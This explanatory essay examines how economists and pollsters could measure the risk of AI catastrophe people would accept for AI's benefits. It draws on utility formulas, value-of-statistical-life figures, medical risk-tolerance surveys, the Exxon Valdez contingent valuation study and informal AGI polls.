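# How Much Catastrophe Risk Would People Accept in Exchange for the Benefits of AI?

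## What it means to accept a risk of catastrophe

Advanced artificial intelligence could make people much richer and let them live longer, but it could also cause a catastrophe that kills most or all of them. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which models the choice between economic growth and extinction risk, points out that AI seems most likely to be dangerous in the same world where it raises living standards most. A person's acceptable risk, written p*, is the highest probability of catastrophe at which that person would still choose to have the benefits of AI.

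A person's p* describes what they want, and it is separate from how likely they think the catastrophe is. Suppose two people would both accept a risk of up to 5% (an invented figure). If one thinks the real risk is 1% and the other thinks it is 20%, they will disagree about whether to build the technology, even though they have the same p*.

### The formula

Three outcomes enter the comparison. U0 is the value to the person of life without the AI benefits, UA the value of a good AI future, and UC the value of the catastrophe. "Value" here means utility, a number that economists attach to each outcome so that a person's choices between gambles follow the probability-weighted average of the numbers. Going ahead with AI is a gamble that gives UA with probability 1 − p and UC with probability p. The person accepts it as long as its average is at least as good as life without the benefits:

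(1 − p) × UA + p × UC ≥ U0

Collecting the terms in p gives UA − p × (UA − UC) ≥ U0. The largest p that satisfies this is

p* = (UA − U0) / (UA − UC)

The numerator is what the person gains if everything goes well, and the denominator is the difference in value between the good future and the catastrophe.

Suppose someone scores the catastrophe at 0, life without the AI benefits at 80 and the good AI future at 100. Their break-even risk, p*, is then (100 − 80) / (100 − 0) = 20%. At that risk, the gamble has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80, the same as life without the AI benefits. If they scored the good AI future at only 82, p* would fall to (82 − 80) / (82 − 0), or about 2.4%.

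Only the ratio of the differences matters, so multiplying every score by ten or adding fifty to each does not change p*. In odds form, p* / (1 − p*) equals the gain, UA − U0, divided by the loss, U0 − UC. This form makes it easy to work backwards from an answer. A person who names 1% implies that the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, and an interviewer could ask whether the person really believes that.

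The formula applies only if UA is better than U0, and U0 is better than UC. People who do not want the AI future have no positive p*, so they would not accept even a small risk. Jones sets the utility of death to zero, which shortens the formula to p* = 1 − U0/UA, and his cutoffs run from about 1% to more than 90% depending on his assumptions. Using zero for UC only sets the scale if the catastrophe is no worse for the person than dying. Many people would think it far worse, because it would also kill their children or end human history. If the person in the example scores the catastrophe at −100 instead of zero, p* drops from 20% to 10%.

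### What a question has to fix

The question "What risk of AI catastrophe would you accept?" leaves nearly all of these quantities unspecified. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argued that accepting a risk always means choosing one option over others, so the risk people accept depends on the options available. It concluded that no single all-purpose number can express what risk a society accepts. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) added that nobody should judge a technology's risks apart from its benefits. A question about AI must specify at least five things before p* has a meaning.

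UA depends on which benefits AI brings, such as faster income growth or a cure for cancer. Jones treats these two separately, and in his model longer life raises the risk worth taking much more than extra income does.

The catastrophe may mean extinction or the death of a tenth of humanity. To someone who cares only about their own survival, a 10% chance that everyone dies is the same as the certainty that a random tenth of people die, because either way their own chance of dying is 10%. Jones assumes in his model that people reason this way. He concedes that many real people don't see the two as equal, and that taking their intuition into account could lower the acceptable risk.

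A 1% risk that people run once is also very different from a 1% risk that they run every year. In the simpler of Jones's two models, people run the yearly risk for 40 years, which brings the total chance of extinction to about one in three. A respondent who hears "1%" with no period specified could have either risk in mind.

The alternative to going ahead may be never having the technology, or having it later and more safely. Which of these applies can change the answer more than any difference in taste. Suppose, with the same invented scores of 0, 80 and 100, that waiting twenty years would bring the same AI future with only a 4% risk, and that the person scores the later arrival 95 instead of 100. Waiting is then worth 0.96 × 95 = 91.2. This replaces the 80 in the formula, so the highest acceptable risk of going ahead falls from 20% to 8.8%. Jones leaves delay out of his calculations, which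 he says apply once further waiting would no longer reduce the risk. A low answer to a survey question might therefore come from someone who dreads catastrophe or from someone who assumes that a safer version is on its way.

Finally, people may be deciding for themselves or for everyone. A private gamble can kill only the person who takes it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also kill people who would have refused the bet. This distinction doesn't matter in Jones's simple model, because everyone in it is alike and shares both the growth and the loss, so the size of the population cancels out. Jones notes that real people would differ, with the poor more willing than the rich to gamble for higher living standards. Someone who applies their own p* to all of humanity overrides those differences. Fischhoff held that no one should decide whether a risk is acceptable without the views of everyone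 who may be exposed to it. A respondent who agrees might accept a much lower risk on behalf of the world than in a private bet.

### Stated and revealed preference

Economists learn what risks people will take by asking them in surveys, which gives stated preferences, or by observing their choices, which gives revealed preferences. Such choices include taking a dangerous job for higher pay, leaving a seatbelt unfastened or paying more for a safer used car.

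Both kinds of evidence feed into the value of a statistical life (VSL), the payment for a small reduction in the risk of death divided by the size of that reduction. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, illustrates the arithmetic with 10,000 people who each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying. On average one of them will die. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, together they would pay 10,000 × $900 = $9 million to prevent that one expected death. A single person's payment gives the same figure:

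$900 ÷ (1/10,000) = $9 million

Viscusi also reported an average value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $9 million, based on American wages. At that average, a worker whose job carries a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death earns about $900 a year more for bearing it. Workers in high-risk jobs have a VSL far below $9 million, while the figure for those in safer jobs can be $20 million or more.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains the same idea with a survey in which 100,000 people say what they would pay to cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. If the average answer is $100, the VSL is $10 million. Governments use such figures to decide which safety rules are worth their cost, and have raised the figures as prices and incomes have grown. The US Department of Transportation put the value at $9.1 million for 2012. The current version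 of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025.

A VSL is valid only for small risks. At $9 million per statistical life, a 10% risk of death would be worth $900,000 and certain death $9 million, but few people could pay $900,000 to avoid that risk, and hardly anyone would accept $9 million to die. The EPA warns that the VSL is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The regulations to which it applies the VSL typically change a person's yearly risk by no more than 1 in 1,000, which is a tenth of even a 1% p*.

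Revealed preference has a further problem with AI because individuals cannot reduce their own exposure to the risk. Workers can choose a safer job, but people who refuse to use a chatbot face the same chance of an AI catastrophe as people who use one all day, so chatbot use is very poor evidence of how much risk people would accept. Direct evidence on p* therefore has to come from what people say. Their behaviour contributes only indirectly, when an economist uses a VSL from the labour market to set the value of life in a model.

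### From Starr to the "Faust parameter"

The first attempts to put a number on acceptable risk relied on people's behaviour. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used the historical record to try to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" He assumed that society had already reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of its activities by trial and error, so he could infer the risks people accept from the risks they live with. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein summarise his two main results in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. Acceptable risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk. People would also accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from something they chose to do, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them with the same benefit, such as food preservatives.

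This method depends on the assumption that people accept the risks they have. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted this, so they asked people directly. In 1978 they had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how much risk would be acceptable in each. The respondents thought most current risks were too high. Their estimates of current risks bore little relation to the benefits they saw, but they said they would accept more risk where they saw more benefit.

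So asking people supported part of Starr's conclusion but undercut his premise. It also complicated his finding about voluntary risks. Slovic and colleagues report that familiarity, control, fairness, the state of knowledge and the potential for mass death also affect what people will tolerate. An AI catastrophe would probably rate poorly on all of these, which is a reason to expect people to be less willing to accept the risk from AI than from a familiar hazard with the same odds. The finding that people reject many of the risks they live with also means that continued AI development does not show that the public has accepted its dangers.

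The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then spending a year at OpenAI working on safety, named the AI version of the question in February 2023. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. His examples included the quantum theory of gravity, the nature of consciousness and why anything exists at all. He wrote that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

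Aaronson's 2% is a p* for an unusual benefit. By the odds form of the formula, it implies that losing the world would be 49 times as bad as getting the answers would be good. He didn't include income or longer life among the benefits, so his figure is not comparable with a threshold for AI that cures diseases. It also comes from one person's introspection, and he qualified it with "might".

Some readers mistook the 2% risk Aaronson would accept for a forecast. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he replied that he had never put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%. After thinking about it, he estimated a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal part in human extinction. It is a coincidence that this estimate equals the risk he would accept. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he put the chance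 of an existential catastrophe this century, even without AI, at well above 2%.

This last belief affects the formula because U0 includes the risk of catastrophe without advanced AI. Suppose the person in the invented example thinks that a world without advanced AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe anyway, from nuclear war or something else. Then U0 is 0.9 × 80 = 72, and p* rises from 20% to 28%, where p now covers every catastrophe possible in the world with AI. A question about only the risk AI adds would need a different number.

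### Five methods and a doubt

Researchers can study p* in five ways. They can directly ask people for the highest probability they would accept. They can use contingent valuation, a survey method that describes a change and asks how much money people would pay for it or accept as compensation for it. They can use a risk-risk trade-off, in which people choose between two dangers, such as a chance of AI catastrophe and the diseases that AI might cure. Economists can calculate p* from a model of utility, as Jones does. Pollsters can ask whether AI development should slow down or pause, which doesn't involve a probability but is closest to the decision governments face.

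A sceptic doubts that any survey of this kind measures a preference at all. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues raised this worry in 1980 about hazards much better understood than advanced AI. They wrote that problems of acceptable risk involve new and subtle questions of value, on which people may not have well-formed preferences. The values people express may then depend heavily on passing influences, including small details of how the question is worded. If they are right, one person could give two very different figures for the same gamble when it is described in two ways, and neither would be that person's real p*.

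## The case for asking people for the highest risk they would accept

The simplest way to learn someone's p* is to describe the benefits and the catastrophe and ask for the highest risk they would accept. The answer is already a probability, whereas converting a payment into a p* requires an assumption about how money compares with survival. A vote to pause AI depends partly on how likely the voter thinks a catastrophe is, but a question about p* can specify the probability.

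Asking people for the highest risk they would accept also lets them weigh the benefits of AI against the danger themselves. An economist who calculates p*, as Jones does, has to guess what the good future, the present and the catastrophe are worth to people. Respondents can count whatever matters to them, including a sick child, a dread of a world without work or a religious belief about how history ends. They can also name any risk from 0% to 100% regardless of their budget, whereas a rich person can offer far more money than a poor one to avoid the same danger.

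Medical researchers already ask patients this kind of question, because some treatments can cure or kill. They call the highest risk a patient would tolerate for a given benefit the "maximum acceptable risk". In one version, the standard gamble, they ask what chance of death a person would accept to get rid of an illness. If death is scored at 0 and perfect health at 1, an answer of 10% implies that life with the illness is worth 0.9. This is the formula for p* with UC = 0 and UA = 1, which simplifies to p* = 1 − U0.

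### Ways to put the question

An interviewer can ask people for the highest risk they would accept, as any number from 0 to 100%. A single answer then gives p*, but many people find the question hard, and they tend to give round numbers. Kratka, Ubel and colleagues, in *HIV Cure Research*, asked 22 people with HIV for the largest chance of death they would accept to be cured. Every answer above 1% and below 99% was a multiple of five, and three people each gave two different answers.

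Rounding is a bigger problem with AI, because answering 1% instead of 0.1% means accepting ten times the risk to everyone alive. Online surveys often use sliders, which can make this worse. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents estimated the chance of extinction on a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of one percentage point. On such a slider, a person with a p* of 0.1% would have to round it to 0% or 1%.

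People find it easier to choose from a list of probabilities. *Risk-Benefit of IBD Drugs* asked doctors to choose the risks they found acceptable in drugs for inflammatory bowel disease. About half accepted a risk of infection below 5% a year, while roughly a fifth chose below 1% and another fifth below 10%. For cancer, about half accepted a risk below 1% over five years and nearly a quarter accepted none. But a list shows respondents what range the researchers consider sensible, and those who would accept more than the highest option can't say how much more.

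The website Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* asked language models, rather than people, what level of unavoidable catastrophic risk would make it better never to build superintelligence. The most popular of the eight options, with 16 of 45 votes, was that even a one-in-a-million chance is unacceptable, but the median vote fell between 0.1% and 1%. The poll illustrates that the most popular answer on a list can be far from the median, though the models' votes are not evidence of what people would accept.

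Researchers can avoid the list by showing each respondent one probability, picked at random, and asking for a yes or a no. People are used to accepting and declining offers, and nobody has to come up with a number. But each answer shows only whether p* is above or below one value, so the survey needs many more people. With 400 respondents at each probability, the share saying yes has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The probability shown can also influence the answer, because someone who is offered a 10% risk may conclude that 10% is a normal amount to consider.

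Asking a series of questions at different risk levels gives more information about each person than asking just one. Medical researchers call this the threshold technique. In a typical example, *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* asked participants to imagine having joint pain and a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. They could do nothing, or take a year of treatment that would cut the chance to 20% but carried three risks of its own. Depending on the first answer, the researchers then raised or lowered one of those risks until the participant switched, while holding the other two fixed. *Different diseases, different needs* used the same technique to study gene therapy for a group of rare inherited disorders.

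A staircase about AI might first ask about a 10% risk, then about 30% after a yes or 3% after a no. Four such questions sort people into 16 ranges. However, the starting value may influence every later answer, and a respondent who misreads the first question has no way to reach the correct range.

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways at once, and a statistician works out afterwards how much weight they gave to each feature. People never have to consider the highest risk they would accept. Johnson and colleagues' *Crohn's Disease Patients' Risk-Benefit Preferences* (2007) is an early medical example. Patients with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, compared imaginary treatments that differed in daily symptoms, complications, time between flare-ups and use of steroids. The treatments also differed in the risks of a rare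 brain infection, other serious infections and lymphoma. The researchers used the patients' choices to calculate the average yearly risk of each of these illnesses that they would accept for a given improvement.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a cure for cancer adds 0.6 points to the appeal of an AI future and each percentage point of catastrophe risk subtracts 0.2. People would then accept up to 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 percentage points of extra risk for the cure. If the experiment also varied income growth, researchers could use the same data to estimate how much extra risk people would accept for that. All the simpler formats would have to repeat every question for each benefit.

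Johnson and colleagues concluded that the patients had well-defined preferences and were willing to accept higher risks for better control of the disease. This is some evidence against doubts that people have such preferences, although the patients knew from experience what relief from their symptoms would be worth.

The division doesn't work for people who won't trade more risk for more benefit. In *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from the treatment in exchange for two more years without a relapse. This figure excludes patients who always tried to keep the risk of death as low as possible, and others whose answers were too erratic to use. A choice experiment about AI would probably include many people who always minimize risk, and leaving them out would make the public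 look more tolerant of risk than it is.

*Beware the Law of Averages*, another study of Crohn's patients, warns that an average tolerance can be wrong for many of the individuals it includes. Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez (2022), in *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)*, point out that the usual calculation gives the acceptable level of one risk while all the others stay fixed, but patients have to accept a treatment's risks together. Someone who would accept either a 3% risk of extinction from AI or a 10% risk of permanent dictatorship on its own has not agreed to accept both.

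### From yes-or-no answers to a distribution

A person says yes to a stated risk if their p* is at least that high. The share of people who say yes at 5% is therefore the share whose p* is 5% or more. Researchers can estimate the whole distribution of p* by asking different people about different probabilities.

Suppose a pollster randomly divides 2,800 people into seven groups of 400 and offers each group the same AI future with a different risk of extinction. The figures in this table are all invented.

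| Risk offered | Share saying yes | Share whose p* lies between this risk and the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 15% |
| 1% | 65% | 20% |
| 5% | 45% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% | 15% |
| 25% | 15% | 7% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% (50% or more) |

The pollster offers one group the AI future with no risk, and 15% refuse it. These people don't want that future even when it is safe, so they have no positive p*. Without this group's answers, the pollster would mistake people like them for people who are terrified of extinction.

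The median is the risk that half of the people would accept. The share saying yes falls from 65% at a 1% risk to 45% at a 5% risk, so it reaches 50% after three-quarters of the drop. If the share falls in a straight line, the median is 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4%. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 1% to 2% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, it is 3.3%. Sampling error matters more than the choice of scale. If the true shares were both five points lower, the straight-line median would be 3%, and if they were both five points higher, it would be 5%.

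The mean is much harder to estimate precisely. It is 8.2% if everyone's p* lies at the bottom of their range and 17.9% if everyone's lies at the top. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 8% of people who said yes at 50%, the highest risk they were offered. If everyone else is placed in the middle of their range, the mean is 11.1% if these people would go no further than 50%, and 15.1% if they would accept any risk at all. The median is the same in both cases.

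Careless answers distort the mean in the same way. A respondent who clicks yes without reading looks like someone with a p* of 100%, and two such people in every hundred would raise the mean by nearly two percentage points. Survey answers about AI can be very lopsided. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023, gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. These were forecasts rather than acceptable risks, but anyone surveying p* should expect a similar gap between the median and the mean, and should publish the full distribution.

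Researchers have drawn curves of this kind for self-driving cars. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people and related the share who accepted a traffic risk to the logarithm of that risk. The respondents were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China (Claims Journal, *Survey*, 2018). Half of them, chosen at random, accepted or rejected a series of death rates for human-driven cars, and the other half did the same for self-driving cars. Comparing the two groups showed that respondents required self-driving cars to cause at least 75% fewer deaths, making them at least four times as safe.

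*Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) reports a similar result in China and South Korea, where participants wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. When the researchers described both kinds of car as equally safe, participants were less willing to accept the self-driving one because they trusted it less. Distrust could lower p* for AI in the same way. A respondent who is told the risk is 5% may assume it is higher, and refuse a gamble they would have accepted if they had believed the figure.

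### What people with HIV would risk for a cure

*What risk of death would people take to be cured of HIV* (Murray, Kratka and colleagues, 2019) put the open-ended question to 200 patients at two Boston hospitals. Nearly all were taking drugs that kept the virus under control, so they could expect to live almost as long as people without HIV. The researchers described a treatment that would kill some patients and cure the rest. As a warm-up, they asked whether the patients would take it with a 1-in-100 chance of death, and then with a 99-in-100 chance, illustrating both with a picture of 100 cartoon figures. They then asked for the largest chance of death each patient would accept.

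The median answer was 10%, but people with the same illness and similar treatment gave answers across the whole scale. About 18% would accept no risk, roughly a quarter would accept 50% or more, and a tenth would accept 90% or more.

The patients had also rated their health on a scale from 0 (dead) to 100. On average, they expected to be at 77.7 in five years if they stayed on their drugs and at 89.1 if cured. With these ratings, the formula gives p* = (89.1 − 77.7) / 89.1 = 12.8%, which is close to the median answer. This is encouraging for the method of asking people directly, though a health rating is only a rough measure of utility.

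The agreement does not hold among individual patients. Those who expected a bigger improvement from the cure did not accept clearly more risk, as they should have if they were weighing the gain against the loss. People with jobs accepted a risk about 15 percentage points higher than people without, after allowing for other differences. Almost 80% of the patients felt some stigma because of HIV. Answers to a direct question could reflect that stigma, which a health rating would leave out, but patients who felt more of it did not accept more risk either.

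Confusion may explain part of this. Of the 200 patients, 21 did not answer the main question, and 24 of the remaining 179 contradicted a "definitely" they had given in the warm-up. The highest limits look especially unreliable. In the warm-up, 26% said they would definitely or probably take a treatment with a 99% chance of death, but only 10% later named a limit of 90% or more. Murray and colleagues doubted that the standard gamble accurately measures people's attitudes to risk, and recommended measures that are easier to understand.

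Some of the extreme answers were sincere, however. AJMC's *Understanding Why HIV-Positive Individuals Would or Would Not Risk Their Lives* reports that nearly a quarter of the 22 patients interviewed would risk near-certain death for a cure, and the researchers judged that these patients understood what this meant. The interviewers asked each person why they would not take more risk, and why not less. Deleting high answers as mistakes would therefore remove some real preferences.

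Letting people judge the benefits for themselves also has a drawback. About a third of the surveyed patients thought a cure would greatly reduce their risk of a heart attack, which Murray and colleagues considered exaggerated. These patients had lived with HIV for a median of 19 years. Respondents to a survey about AI would know much less about the benefits, so the interviewer would have to describe them, or at least ask what people had imagined.

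We can infer little about the level of p* for AI from the 10% median, because the patients were risking only their own lives to escape an illness they already had. But the study does show that most people will answer such a question, and that the format affects the answers most at the top of the scale.

### Direct questions about AI

As of December 2026, no survey of a representative sample appears to have asked people what risk of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Aaronson's 2% is one person's answer, and the other direct evidence comes from informal votes.

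*Quick polls on AGI doom*, run on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, asked for the highest acceptable risk most explicitly: "At what P(doom) is it unacceptable to develop AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what humans can do, and P(doom) is the probability that it ends in disaster. The median answer was 1%. But only five to seven people answered, all volunteers from a community that worries about AI far more than most, and *Quick polls on AGI doom* says it is unclear how meaningful the result is.

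The respondents also meant different things by "doom". In an earlier question, about 80% of 21 people did not count a loss of human control in which nobody was killed. One person who did count it would have accepted a P(doom) of 80%, because an AI in charge might still help to end poverty and ageing. Accepting such a high risk can be reasonable if "doom" is only slightly worse than life without AI. With the earlier invented scores of 80 for life without AI and 100 for the good future, a person who scores "doom" at 75 has a p* of (100 − 80) / (100 − 75) = 80%. The same person would accept only 20% if "doom" meant a catastrophe scored at zero.

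Another commenter rejected the question. He thought it was the same as asking what percentage of the world's population one is willing to kill, and called both a million and a billion expected deaths "monstrous". In his view, no benefit entitles anyone to gamble unilaterally with everybody's life. The poll's author replied that a 0.01% chance of extinction already means about a million expected deaths, while billions of people will die in the coming decades without AGI. He also asked whether the gamble would be acceptable if the United Nations voted for it.

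The objection is partly about who has the right to decide, and a survey can separate this from how much risk people want to take. If it doesn't, a respondent who would welcome the gamble after a fair vote, but refuses to impose it on others, will answer zero. A follow-up question asking why people answered zero, like the ones in the HIV interviews, would identify these respondents.

An informal web vote avoids this problem by making the decision collective. Visitors imagine that experts know how to build superintelligence but will build it only if most people in the world vote yes. If it is built, there is a 90% chance of a utopia in which every disease is cured, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person is today. There is also a 10% chance that everyone dies. A yes vote means that the voter's p* for this very generous offer is at least 10%.

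The vote is a yes-or-no question about a single probability, so even a perfect sample would show only how many people accept that one level of risk. The voters are self-selected, and the page displays estimates from well-known AI figures that put the danger at 10% to 20%, which could make a 10% risk seem ordinary. Voters also aren't told what happens after a no, so some may refuse because they expect a safer version later.

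Larger surveys don't ask people for the highest risk they would accept. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled in May and June 2026 thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. These voters were making a forecast, and they could have any p*. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring a threshold, in five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought the chance of extinction would have to be around 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. But people can put poverty or disease first at a 10% risk of extinction and still refuse to add 1% to that risk for the benefits of AI.

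Pollsters could fill this gap fairly easily. In May 2026, YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) asked a random half of 1,112 American adults to imagine a worldwide private vote with a red and a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. About 64% chose blue and 19% chose red. People willing to answer that question could also say yes or no to an AI gamble, and pollsters who can randomly choose which half of a sample sees a question can just as easily show each person a different probability of catastrophe.

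## The case for asking what people would pay

People can tell an interviewer that no risk from AI is acceptable without giving anything up. If the interviewer adds that their taxes would rise with every reduction in the risk, they have to decide how much other spending they would sacrifice for safety. This is the main reason economists like to ask about money. A household that pays $200 for AI safety cannot spend it on food or a holiday, and a government with a limited budget has to choose between AI safety, hospitals and roads.

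Officials can also compare a payment directly with the cost of a programme, which they can't do with a p* of 3%. The result often depends on how much people value a life. *Evaluating investments in asteroid detection*, from the University of Virginia's Darden business school, describes a cost-benefit analysis of two telescopes, costing $700 million and $800 million, that could spot dangerous asteroids. The researchers found that the value they assigned to each human life mattered more than anything else in their model.

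Nobody sells a lower risk of AI catastrophe the way carmakers sell safer cars, so researchers cannot infer what people would pay for it from what they buy. They can instead use contingent valuation, which means asking people whether they would support a public programme at a given cost to their household.

### How the Exxon Valdez survey worked

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef off Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Most Americans would never go there, but many cared about it. The State of Alaska funded a survey to estimate what preventing such damage was worth to them. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes the survey's design, which took 18 months and used six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a random sample of American homes and questioned 1,043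 people, a response rate of 75%.

Each interview lasted about 40 minutes, and the interviewers spent nearly half of that time explaining the situation. They said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no species was threatened with extinction, and that the bird populations should recover within three to five years. They showed photographs of the area and its wildlife but none of oiled birds. When the researchers were unsure which of two designs to use, they chose the one likely to produce lower payments.

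The interviewers then described a programme to prevent a second spill. For ten years, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound and, if an accident happened, keep the oil from spreading. Oil companies and households would each pay a special tax towards the programme. The researchers considered raising the money through oil prices but decided against it because Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and petrol prices were unstable. They chose a single payment because people in the focus groups felt committed to only the first few years of a longer series of payments.

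The researchers then randomly assigned each household a cost of $10, $30, $60 or $120, and respondents voted for or against the programme at that cost. Just before the vote, the interviewers mentioned good reasons for voting no, such as having more important things to spend the money on. The share who voted for the programme was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120.

Everyone then voted again at a second price. Someone who had accepted $10 was asked about $30, and someone who had refused it was asked about $5. The two votes gave a range for the most each household would pay. The interviewers also asked people why they had voted as they did and whether they believed the escort ships would work. They let people who only weakly supported the programme change their votes.

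Carson and colleagues fitted a curve to the votes and estimated that the median household would pay $30. The mean was much less certain, as it is for p*. It was $97 with one curve and $79 with another that allowed some households to pay nothing. Without assuming a curve, they could say only that the mean was at least $54. They multiplied the median by the number of English-speaking households, roughly 91 million, to get $2.8 billion.

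The answers followed a sensible pattern. Support fell as the price rose, richer people were willing to pay more, and only 17 of the 1,043 respondents agreed to pay more than 1% of their income. Another national survey two years later gave almost identical estimates. But about a third of respondents thought the escort ships would prevent only some of the damage or none. If everyone had believed the programme would work completely, the median would have been about $42. Others objected that Exxon should pay for everything, and removing the effect of that objection raised the median to $37.

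The Coast Guard later adopted a very similar programme. When a tanker leaving Valdez had steering trouble, an escort ship pushed it away about 100 feet from the rocks.

### What the NOAA panel recommended

Exxon sponsored a conference volume that attacked the method. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency writing the rules on damages from oil spills, asked a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could rely on the method. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) recommended interviewing a random sample of people in person or by telephone and asking for a yes-or-no vote on a tax. It said interviewers should accurately describe the programme the tax would fund, remind people what else they could buy with the money, let them decline to vote, and ask for their reasons. The panel also preferred to ask what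 people would pay to prevent a harm, because questions about the compensation they would accept tend to produce higher figures.

The panel would consider a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer, misunderstood the task, or gave reasons unrelated to the programme's cost or value. It would also reject a survey if the answers hardly changed with the amount of damage. Surveys that avoided these problems could be reliable enough to serve as "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment", although the panel expected people to overstate what they would pay.

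Arrow and colleagues also worried about asking for one payment at a time. A household might offer $50 to prevent one kind of environmental damage, but if it offered the same for every kind, it could run out of income. A survey about AI would have this problem too, because the same household might also want protection from pandemics and nuclear war. The panel noted that market researchers are better at estimating which of two things people prefer than exactly how much they would pay. It suggested asking people whether they would pay more or less to prevent a new spill than to prevent a standard one. For AI, an interviewer could ask whether people would pay more or less for an AI safety programme than for a familiar road safety programme.

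### A payment to reduce the risk from AI

Suppose a survey describes a programme of testing and inspection that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone from 2% to 1%. A typical household of 2.5 people would pay $200 a year for it for ten years. (All these figures are invented.) The household pays $2,000 in total and prevents 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025 expected deaths among its own members, which implies a VSL of

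$2,000 ÷ 0.025 = $80,000

This is 1/125 of the usual figure of about $10 million. At $10 million, the household would have to pay $250,000 for the same reduction, or $25,000 a year.

The difference has a large effect on p*. Suppose AI would also make the household $10,000 a year richer over the same ten years. If avoiding each percentage point of risk is worth $200 a year to the household, it should accept a 50% risk in exchange. If avoiding each point is worth $25,000 a year, it should accept only a 0.4% risk. Both calculations assume that every point is worth the same and that people would accept a risk for the amount they would pay to avoid it, although they usually demand more. Anyone using the $200 figure to estimate p* first needs to know why it is so low.

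Tight budgets are part of the reason households would pay so little. Few could pay $25,000 a year. Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. But most households could afford more than $200, so their budgets don't explain why they stop there.

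Researchers could test this by offering other households a programme that cuts the risk by only 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that cut is worth $2,500 to a household of 2.5 people, or $250 a year, which many could afford. If these households also offered about $200 a year, their VSL would be $8 million, close to the usual figure. That would show that people had offered what seemed a reasonable sum for a good cause and had ignored how much safety they were buying.

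Disbelief could also lower the payment. A household that gives the programme a one-in-ten chance of working is really paying for a reduction of 0.1 points, so its VSL is $800,000. For disbelief to explain the whole gap, the household would have to think the chance was below 1%. In the Exxon Valdez survey, full confidence in the escort ships would have raised the median by only 40%. People would probably be more sceptical about AI, because escorting a tanker is much easier to understand than making an AI system safe. They may also doubt that the tax will last. A household that expects to pay for only three years has offered $600. Some people may refuse to pay because they think AI companies should.

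It is also possible that people really do value reducing this risk less than reducing their risk of dying at work. If everyone dies together, nobody is left grieving or orphaned. But many people would pay to protect strangers and future generations too. The $80,000 figure counts only deaths within the household, so it overstates what these people would pay for their own safety.

### What people would pay to prevent other catastrophes

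As of December 2026, there appears to be no contingent valuation study of an AI catastrophe or an asteroid impact. The closest surveys concern epidemics. *Willingness to pay for an early warning system for infectious diseases* (Himmler, van Exel and colleagues, 2020) reports an early 2018 survey of 3,140 people in six European countries on how much they would pay in monthly taxes for an international system to detect and contain outbreaks. The average was €21.80 a month per household, and the median was €10.

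These figures exclude people who refused to pay on principle. About 15% of the sample offered nothing, and two-thirds of them did so in protest, mostly because they thought the system was the government's responsibility. The remaining answers were not arbitrary. Half of the people with home contents insurance thought the warning system was worth about as much to them as the insurance. Their offers differed from their actual premiums by about €5 a month on average.

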